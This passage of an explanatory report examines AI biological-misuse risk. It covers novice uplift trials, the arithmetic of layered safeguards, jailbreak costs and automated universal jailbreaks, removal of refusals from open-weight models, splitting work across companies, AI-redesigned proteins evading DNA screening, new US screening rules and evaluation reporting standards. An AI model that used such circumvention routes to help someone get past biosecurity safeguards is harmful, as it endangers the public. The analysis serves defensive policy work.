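| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer: long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Differences between the tasks help explain the gap between the two studies. A test question needs only a right answer, but a laboratory project has many steps, and help with one step does little if everyone gets stuck on another. The age of the models cannot explain the gap, because both studies used much the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

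If novices have independent chances of 55% of growing the cells, 25% of assembling the DNA and 45% of producing the virus, about 6% will complete all three steps. If AI raises only the first chance, to 69%, the share rises to about 8%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77. The figures for growing cells come from the trial and the others are invented, but there was a similar bottleneck in the trial. The models could explain routine procedures step by step but were much worse at choosing DNA fragments and materials. The AI group requested its first materials sooner, but it asked for the right ones no more often.

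The last row of the table suggests another reason. For that problem, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the published paper it was based on, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. Much of a model's value to novices may therefore come from helping them find and understand the right source. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

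In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a beginner can find it easier to photograph a failing experiment than to describe it well. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells than those who used them less, so a novice probably can't make up for poor questions by asking more of them.

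The trial's chat transcripts often contradict several of these explanations, which assume that the models had the right answer and that people failed to extract or apply it. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments. Joe Torres, who led the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice had little chance of catching these errors, though an expert might have.

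### Newer models

The transcript analysis makes the trial less reassuring than it first appeared. If bad advice contributed to the novices' failures, later models can remove that cause, whereas a better chat model would not have changed much if the main problem was a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues show a 2026 model recommending the correct fragments where a mid-2025 model got them wrong. Novices would still have to do the physical work, and only a new trial could show how many more would finish with correct advice.

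How much a lack of practical skill holds people back is disputed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. The trial partly supports their view. The organisers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. However, only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory.

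Models now score much higher on written tests than they did in the 2025 studies. SecureBio tested a version of an OpenAI model before its release, and it scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all of those experts. When models did worse than experts, a low score helped a company rule out danger. A score above every expert cannot do that, but it also does not show that a novice could do the work with a model's help.

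Companies' own findings about their newest models are less reassuring than the trial's results, but outsiders have to take them largely on trust. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some biological tasks and can "provide operational support on others", Hindustan Times reported. The company's June system card also warns about what Mythos 5 without safeguards could do for well-resourced attackers. Both claims concern trained people, whom neither study of novices covers. A company has some commercial interest in describing its model as brilliant at biology, but it also has reason not to exaggerate the danger, because a finding of serious risk commits it to costly safeguards.

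Current models still have weaknesses on tests closer to daily laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench* at the start-up Gamow Labs from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent receives the records the laboratory had at the time and must choose the next experiment. The best two agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues based on what the laboratory had decided. The test is small, each agent tried each task once, and the laboratory's choice isn't always the only good one.

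The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Supplying such a hint usually takes a trained biologist, so today's models may help people who already have some skill more than they help novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar benchmark of 100 routine tasks, in which agents must read raw and sometimes ambiguous data. OpenAI reports that its models improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra but still fall short in some areas.

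### The experiment nobody can run

No study can directly measure how much AI models help a would-be attacker, because that would mean asking people to make a biological weapon and seeing who succeeded. Even a more limited study, of whether AI can help someone build an influenza virus, is often impossible or inadvisable for safety reasons, according to Steph Guerra of RAND in a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, each of which leaves out part of the problem.

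Active Site's trial used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the process into separate tasks instead of asking participants to carry one project from start to finish. Those choices made it easier than a real attack. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study in the evenings, ask anyone for help, or continue past eight weeks, limits that a patient attacker would not face.

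Results from even a good trial go out of date quickly. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an account by one of the people who ran this one. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for building leading biology benchmarks. The account describes skilled staff as scarcer than money and proposes a trial about every six months, with quick tests of each new model in between.

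That schedule assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds that its model helps attackers. It can do this for a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model six months after release.

Some researchers want to make the quick tests more informative by tying them to what happened in the trials. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes a proposal for "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record in detail how participants used a model, match their successes and failures to particular benchmark questions, and then run those questions on each new model. If novices kept failing because the model chose the wrong materials, for example, a test of how well a model chooses materials would be a better warning sign than a general biology score.

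The organisation Active Site wants to use its trial data to build a simulated laboratory, according to *Active Site*, a page from the research training programme MATS. A person or an AI agent would choose a step and get the result that comparable trial participants got. Researchers could use the simulation to assess a model within days of its release. It would be least reliable when a new model led people to try something that no earlier participant had tried, which may be when a warning matters most.

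Forecasts are meant to connect performance on laboratory tasks to the risk of an actual outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted the trial's result and judged factors that it did not measure. Their forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual figures. If they misjudged an eight-week study by that much, their estimates for something as rare as a biological attack should have wide margins of error.

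Studies of experts would be harder still. METR notes that specialist teams are hard to recruit and that success in original research is hard to define. Work on new dual-use designs would also need much stricter oversight. So no public trial comparable to the one with novices supports companies' claims about how much their models help experts.

Active Site expects data from a new trial with novices in 2026. It has published no results so far.

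### What each view can fairly claim

The only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI, although informed people had expected a big one. According to METR, several of them lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat, which was reasonable. But the trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025. It does not show that the models of late 2026, which give better advice, are safe, and it did not measure how much AI helps experts. The trial is not evidence of danger either, and quoting the 1.4 without its interval overstates what Hong and colleagues found.

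The case for strong company safeguards depends more on timing than on proof of harm. According to METR's account, classifiers probably take months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to show danger would start too late. This justifies having safeguards ready, but it does not establish how many harmless questions a company should block in the meantime. When a developer cites its own unpublished tests to justify a strict setting, it is asking scientists to accept restrictions without being able to check the evidence for them.

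The best argument for outside checks is that the public evidence covers models more than a year old, while the companies that sell current models hold most of the evidence about them. SecureBio's test shows that outsiders can examine a new model before its release, at least on written questions.

People who would put the main defence at DNA suppliers and in public health can point out that the trial gave every participant a working laboratory and materials. An attacker would first have to obtain both, and no study of a chat model tests how hard that is. They should be more cautious about citing the low completion rate, because nine novices still finished the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without any AI.

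METR's account gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. Added to the internet group's rate, that gain would mean more than one in five novices completing the core tasks. Such a result would arguably meet the first of Panjabi's triggers, that people without advanced expertise are using AI to solve problems that once needed an expert. Governments and companies have not agreed to adopt that trigger, so they would choose their response after the result came in.

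## Whether several imperfect safeguards add up to strong protection

Every safeguard fails some of the time, and companies that stack several of them expect one to catch what another misses. An example with invented numbers shows how much the combined protection depends on whether they are right.

### The arithmetic of layers

Several imperfect safeguards can add up to strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose a company has four such safeguards, each of which stops 80% of attempts at misuse. The share of attempts that get past all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which is one in 625.

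Now suppose that 5% of attempts use a method that defeats all four safeguards. All of these succeed, as do 0.16% of the rest, so 5.15% of attempts get through, about 32 times as many as before. A fifth safeguard that the same method defeats would lower the figure only to 5.03%. A fifth safeguard that stops 80% of attempts, whether or not they use that method, would lower it to about 1%.

An attacker can also keep trying. With a 0.16% chance of success per try, someone who makes 100 independent tries has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. But suppose each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, because the company bans the person permanently or the police start investigating. The attacker then gets about ten tries on average, and the chance of ever succeeding falls to 1.6%.

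| Invented example | One try | 100 tries, no consequences | Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent safeguards | 0.16% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Same, but 5% of tries use a method that defeats all four | 5.15% | Over 99% | 35% |

Enforcement helps in both rows, but with a shared weakness the attacker still succeeds about a third of the time. Enforcement also helps less when banned users return. If half of them come back under a new name, each failure ends the campaign only 5% of the time, and the 1.6% roughly doubles. The operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case was back within days. On these numbers, a company gains more from removing shared weaknesses and keeping banned users out than from adding another layer of the same kind.

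Real safeguards share weaknesses for ordinary reasons. The same staff may decide what a model should refuse and what its classifiers should block, so both can miss a topic those staff overlooked. Anthropic's biology classifier let through most of the toxin work in the company's five cases because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices making known weapons. A second classifier designed for the same purpose would have let that work through too. Vetting can create a similar problem. OpenAI runs GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking because it has vetted the customers, so if it approves the wrong customer, neither vetting nor blocking protects against that customer.

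The example simplifies what happens when attackers try repeatedly. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it for every later question, so one success in the table might represent a single answer or help with a whole project.

### How long biological safeguards hold

Testers usually measure a safeguard by the time or money they need to get past it. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The figure covers only certain kinds of malicious request and compares two particular models, so it shows what is possible but doesn't measure how fast the whole industry is improving.

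The Institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. It attributes the large differences between systems mostly to how much work and money each company had put into its defences. Protection therefore doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable, because it depends on companies investing in it, and they can choose to invest less.

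Much of this spending appears to have gone to biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A news story about an easy jailbreak may therefore reveal little about how well the same model's biological safeguards work.

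The hours experts spend looking for a jailbreak are a less reliable measure of protection once a computer can do the searching. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that expert testers had already used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks in one version of Anthropic's classifiers.

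For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI researchers attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. The results combine chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so the ranking for biology alone could differ.

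An attacker who can choose among these models will look for the cheapest one to break, so two excellent guardrail systems offer little protection if a third company sells a similarly capable model with poor guardrails. Even a cost of $14,000 mainly deters individuals, since an organised group would probably spend much more on a laboratory.

Real attackers also risk being caught, which helps the defender but is missing from these tests. Testers who have a company's permission do not risk losing their accounts or hearing from the police, so their results belong in the middle column of the table above. Someone who needs five hours to jailbreak a hosted model may spend those hours sending suspicious requests from an account the company can watch. A safeguard that only delays attackers is still valuable if an investigator acts during the delay, but far less so if nobody reads the alert until the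 following week.

The results are worse for biological AI tools. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers could build barriers into these tools to stop AI agents from operating them for a user, and found the barriers ineffective against today's agents. For now, controlling such use depends more on the company that runs the agent, which can train it to respect these limits and monitor what it does. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, there may be no company able to do this.

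### Open-weight models

Someone who has an open-weight model avoids most of a company's safeguards at once. Only the refusals trained into the model remain, and RAND's 2026 study found these trivial and cheap to remove. Steph Guerra said in her RAND interview that many capable actors could remove them.

Developers would like a model's parameters to contain safeguards that survive tampering. Guerra calls this the ideal but says it is unclear whether anyone will achieve it. Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute has seen less progress in protecting open-weight models than hosted ones.

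Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve, because users who are blocked can switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 14% chance of completing some dangerous task with the best hosted model and a 4% chance with an unguarded open-weight model. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would reduce the beginner's chance by ten percentage points. If the open-weight model gave a 10% chance, the same safeguards would reduce it by only four points. A company's safeguards can therefore become less valuable as open-weight models improve, even if the safeguards work as well as before.

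RAND found the open-weight models it tested quite comparable to frontier models, which suggests a small gap. The gap may be larger for the newest systems, and developers of open-weight models may take some time to close it. Even if safeguards only delay the spread of an ability, the delay has some value if governments and DNA suppliers use it to strengthen their own defences. The anonymous biologist who thinks restrictions on American models would gain less than a year considers that too little to justify hindering research. Someone who expects better DNA screening within that year could reasonably disagree.

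Filtering training data is a partial answer because the effect remains in the model's parameters after release. A user who removes the model's refusals can get it to answer any question, but its answers to dangerous ones may contain little useful information. Early work also suggests that filtered models are harder to retrain for harmful purposes. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), a list of measures for AI in biology, includes techniques for removing information among its priorities.

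Filtering training data gives only partial protection because a user can restore the missing knowledge, as researchers did with Evo 2. It also depends on every leading developer of open-weight models taking part, since attackers can switch to an unfiltered model of similar ability if one of them releases it.

Controlling the data itself would make retraining harder. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open biological tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access to protect their property. She wants large public projects to produce data for medicine, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists receive the sets most open to misuse. Human genome data offers a precedent, since access to some of it is already managed to protect donors' privacy. But a pathogen database would have to keep out some of the people most qualified to use it, which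 is a different task from protecting privacy. The restrictions could also slow science, a concern that Axios raises too.

### Users who spread their work over several companies

Hosted models have a related weakness in that a person can split a project between two companies so that neither sees enough to be alarmed. When the platform in the chikungunya case turned to other companies' models, Anthropic could not see those models' outputs.

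AI companies could greatly reduce false alarms by comparing warning signs. Suppose a million scientists each use three companies' AI systems, and ten of these scientists are attackers. Each company independently flags half of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. One company's list would contain five attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, too many to investigate. If the companies kept only the people whom at least two of them had flagged, the list would still contain about five attackers, but only about 300 innocent people.

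The real gain would be smaller because the companies would make some of the same mistakes. A virologist's routine questions, for example, are likely to set off all three systems. If a second company also flagged one in ten of the innocent people on the first company's list, about 1,000 innocent people would be on both lists.

Companies would first need a reliable way to recognise the same person on different services, which resellers make hard. They would also need a shared standard for what counts as a warning sign. Otherwise, a cautious company could flag so many people that another company's few serious cases are overlooked.

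Scientists would need protection as well. If one company wrongly bans a researcher, they can go to a competitor, but a shared ban list could shut them out of every major model at once. A fair system would limit how long companies keep a name, record why they added it, and give the person a way to challenge it. Privacy law may limit what companies can exchange, and competition law may be a concern because rivals would be agreeing on whom not to serve.

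Somebody also has to receive the information and act on it. Staff at Sentinel Bio, the pandemic-prevention funder, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) that they want to develop ways to relay signs of misuse to law enforcement. They regard this as an increasingly crucial complement to refusals and access controls. Involving the police would also make false alarms more harmful, because an innocent scientist might then face a police inquiry as well as a closed account.

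Sharing warning signs works best if it includes businesses other than AI companies. Someone who asks three companies' chat models about a virus and then orders related DNA has left signs with four businesses. The DNA supplier's evidence is especially useful because it concerns a physical order and exists even if the person used an open-weight model that generated no report. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* also lists checks on data and activity logs before a supplier makes DNA. Such a check could link an order to how the DNA was designed, but only if the design software had kept a log.

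### Synthesis screening

Checks on synthetic DNA orders are close to the independent fifth safeguard in the arithmetic, because a trick that makes a chat model answer doesn't affect a supplier's screening software. The supplier checks orders for sequences linked to pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, its staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

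Many responsible suppliers of synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. But Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away. A supplier that skips it can deliver faster and may win the order that a careful competitor declined.

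Most screening software compares an order with databases of known threats, so it is less reliable when AI can produce a sequence that looks unfamiliar but works like a known threat. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some proteins redesigned with AI could evade the software in computer tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had shipped fixes before the study came out. According to The Washington Times (2025), which appears to describe the same work, a Microsoft team both got past the protections and fixed them.

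People with good intentions found the gap first, told the companies that could close it and delayed publication until those companies had closed it. But the fix protects only suppliers that install it, and it does not cover the next gap. The Hindustan Times article compares this work to maintenance, which needs a steady budget even though nobody notices when it succeeds. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly argues against relying on fixed lists of dangerous sequences. It notes that AI cannot yet design truly novel organisms, but warns that efforts to expand the lists could fall behind because data collection is slow and uneven.

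Sentinel Bio has supported screening for years, so its doubts deserve attention. Monrad and colleagues say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer sufficient by itself because of recent advances in assembling genomes. They add that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless suppliers update them. They remain optimistic and are working on checks for shorter sequences and on better software, but they say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust than they had hoped.

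Under Sentinel's plan, more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA inside a customer's laboratory, would screen both orders and customers by 2030. The plan also aims for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If that 90% applies to the companies that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would both screen and pass the test. That would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who picks a supplier at random, but hardly one for an attacker who knows which suppliers are in the other 28%. The plan therefore includes keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with openness, because customers and legislators have good reasons to ask which suppliers fail.

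### New US rules on DNA orders

The US government took a long time to move from advice to enforceable rules on gene synthesis screening. The health department issued its first comprehensive guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A 2024 framework required scientists, as a condition of federal research funding, to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, but no replacement was ready at the time, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

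The White House released the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

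NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by acting as an attacker would. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the older arrangement. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which must refuse a job unless verified software has approved it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will set common procedures and deadlines, which AI companies do not have for suspicious conversations.

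A researcher who commits a violation can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people who receive federal money. These penalties give universities a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy, so the system has a kind of lasting enforcement that account bans often lack.

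But these penalties work only on people who want federal money. NTI points out that the policy doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

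Specialists quoted in *Science* gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA qualified praise, according to a Chinese summary of the report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the large amount of work it has to do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but leave gaps that a determined buyer might exploit. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain dangerous DNA.

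Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop synthesisers apply to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it, so many will remain in use. Some ways of altering a pathogen also do not begin with synthetic DNA. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. The government is phasing the rules in over 340 days, so they will not be fully in force until October 2027.

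### The bills in Congress

Legislation could cover the customers that the policy misses. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The bill would also order a review of the government's existing powers and create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

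NTI wants Congress to combine the two and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue the rules and would review them every two years. NIST's tests would include sequences designed with AI. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

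Support for a law is unusually broad. An open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and the heads of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA suppliers that already screen would benefit from a rule that made their cheaper competitors do the same. AI companies would gain a second line of defence while other businesses paid most of the cost. These interests help explain why companies would ask for regulation, but they don't make the proposal wrong. Gammack also mentions a California bill, AB 1864, but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be easy to avoid.

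Buyers can avoid national rules too. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that uptake remains uneven around the world and that many suppliers, especially in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could draw foreign suppliers into screening without a treaty. Market access gives suppliers with many American customers a reason to screen, but it has little influence on those that sell only in their own countries.

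### RAND's nine measures

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) recommends nine measures that are meant to reinforce one another, including several of these defences. They fall into four groups, each of which works best against a different kind of attacker. The last column compares them with what an AI company controls.

| Measures | Whom they mainly hinder | What one AI company can supply alone |
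|---|---|---|
| Three on limiting who can get hazardous knowledge and AI tools, for example by protecting open-weight models and vetting the users of sensitive ones | Lone actors with little expertise or money | Limits on its own models |
| One on screening products and customers for materials that could go into a weapon | Lone actors who cannot easily make or obtain the materials another way | Almost nothing |
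| Two on detection: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Actors with enough resources to get round the barriers | Monitoring of its own users, and its own contribution to any exchange |
| Three on deterrence: early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | Well-funded groups and states | Almost nothing |

A company can therefore help with access and detection, but can do little about the rest. The measures it can take alone also mainly address the weakest attackers. RAND thinks states and well-funded groups are more likely to hold back if an attack becomes more expensive or they expect to be caught.

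How well the deterrence measures work depends on what the attacker wants. A government that fears retaliation may give up a plan if investigators are likely to trace the attack. Someone who expects to die, or who wants society to collapse, has much less to fear from being identified. Rapid response could discourage even some of these people, since an attack that doctors can contain quickly may not seem worth the effort. That is why Axios describes public-health preparedness in RAND's strategy as deterrence as well as response.

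Tracing an outbreak to its source has proved difficult in the past. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times recounts. Further inquiries connected the deaths to an accidental release from a weapons programme. The prospect of an investigation may not deter a state that expects to be able to deny its involvement for years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that AI could help investigators but might also be used to design agents that existing methods cannot trace, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

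RAND's measures are less likely than a single company's safeguards to share one weakness, because they belong to different organisations and detect different things. A jailbreak or a stolen login does not stop a DNA supplier from screening orders or a hospital from noticing an outbreak. But RAND considers today's safeguards too fragmented to work together. If an AI company, a DNA supplier and a health agency each have one worrying sign and never compare them, each might dismiss its own as harmless. RAND concludes that detection needs shared infrastructure that no company, agency or country can build alone.

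RAND says the nine measures together could meaningfully lower the risk, but it would be hard to calculate by how much. Nobody knows how often attackers would find a route around several of them, the figure that mattered most in the invented example. RAND also warns that several measures become less effective if the United States acts alone and that some will take years to build. Until October 2027 at the earliest, company safeguards will operate alongside DNA screening that is still partly voluntary, even for federally funded laboratories.

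## How a company's safeguards are assessed

AI companies publish reports with their major models, and many of these reports conclude that the biological risk is acceptable. Checking that conclusion means answering three questions that the reports often don't separate: what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards, how well the safeguards work, and whether the company acts on its test results. Good evidence on one question is weak evidence on the others. For example, a company can carefully measure a model's knowledge of virology and still guard the model badly, or run excellent tests whose results nobody with authority reads before the launch.

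### What the model can do

Testers have three main ways to study a model's abilities, according to a taxonomy by the Frontier Model Forum. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can easily repeat on every new model. In red-teaming, people or programs act as an attacker would and adjust their approach in response to the model's answers. Controlled studies, such as Active Site's laboratory trial, come closest to measuring uplift but take much longer.

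Testers usually switch the safeguards off when they measure what a model can do, because otherwise they would count a refusal as a lack of ability. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, compares Muse Spark with three competitors but leaves out Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the biology tests because that model refused so many of the questions. A low score would have reflected Anthropic's safeguards instead of the model's knowledge. SecureBio asks developers for two versions of a model, one as close as possible to what customers will get and one without safety filters or safety training, so that it can study ability and protection separately.

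A low score can mislead even when the safeguards are off. NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI convened a working group in 2026 to make different organisations' biological tests of AI models easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* explains that a low score helps rule out a dangerous ability only if the test could have detected it and the testers drew out the model's best performance. Drawing out that performance, known as *elicitation*, includes giving the model suitable tools, instructions and time. Setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and reports do not always mention the setting.

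High scores are hard to interpret too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the publicly described benchmarks in recent company reports have all *saturated* quickly, meaning models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI also finds that outsiders know very little about the quality of most other biological tests. NTI adds that an evaluator can't draw a conclusion about risk from any score without a *threat model*, which describes the attacker, the setting and the path to harm. For example, better troubleshooting advice could help someone with a working laboratory far more than someone who cannot obtain the materials.

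### How well the safeguards hold

A safeguard evaluation tests the model with its protections on. Testers can make dangerous requests directly and count the refusals, which shows how the model responds to a careless or unskilled user. To learn how it responds to a determined user, they need red-teamers to try to get past the protections.

Either result applies only to the version the testers used. A company that changes a classifier, adds a search tool or offers the model through another cloud service needs new evidence. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for example, covers a version of Muse Spark that spends more time reasoning. It notes that the extra reasoning improved the model's performance on dual-use tasks, and that Meta checked whether the existing safeguards still worked.

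Specialists do not yet know how to measure how effective every layer is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by function but does not recommend a best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

A further step is to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, given how long attackers need to get around it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an *uplift model* for this. A developer enters red-team results, capability test results and assumptions about attackers, and the uplift model estimates how far the safeguards would dissuade people from misuse. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If a jailbreak takes five hours, for example, it matters how many would-be attackers would give up after four, and nobody has good data on that. Developers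 also need to revise the estimate after release, because more people will try to get around the safeguards and will find new ways to do it.

### Whether the company acts on its findings

An assessor can't answer this question with a benchmark and has to look at documents and records, most obviously the company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks section by section. It gives G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 30% for its deployment measures, noting that the company's framework defines them in detail for three levels but not for the fourth. A grade like this can expose a gap in the rules, but a company with excellent rules may still ignore them.

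Records, and especially their dates, come closer to showing what a company does. If staff finished the biological tests the evening before a launch, the results can hardly have influenced it. An assessor can also check whether an alarming result led to a change that customers would notice. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, even though the block annoyed paying users.

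Two companies may act differently on the same result, and outsiders need to know why. NTI's working group plans an exercise in which evaluators all receive the same finding and decide what it means for safeguards, deployment and release. The organisers will then work out whether the participants disagreed about the likely attacker, about how much risk their organisations accept, or about the evidence, which is the only one of these disagreements that better testing can settle.

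### Standards for what companies report

Medicine has had similar trouble with trials that researchers described too vaguely for anyone to check, and medical researchers responded with reporting standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose one for AI companies' chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and the companies themselves. STREAM's criteria fall into six groups:

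- *Threat relevance*: which danger the test concerns, and what score would raise or remove concern.
- *Construction and grading*: how many questions there are, who wrote them and how graders marked the answers.
- *Elicitation*: the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers drew out its best performance.
- *Model performance*: average or best scores, the uncertainty around them and the number of runs.
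- *Baseline*: how human experts did on the same test, or why no such comparison was possible.
- *Interpretation*: what the company concluded, what would prove it wrong, how long staff had to consider the results before deployment, and whether anyone notable disagreed.

The last group is the most unusual part of the standard because it bears on whether a company acts on its findings. STREAM's scope is otherwise narrow. McCaslin and colleagues say that it covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a company could get full marks for a thorough report of a poor test. The first version also leaves out red-teaming, which provides much of the evidence on safeguards.

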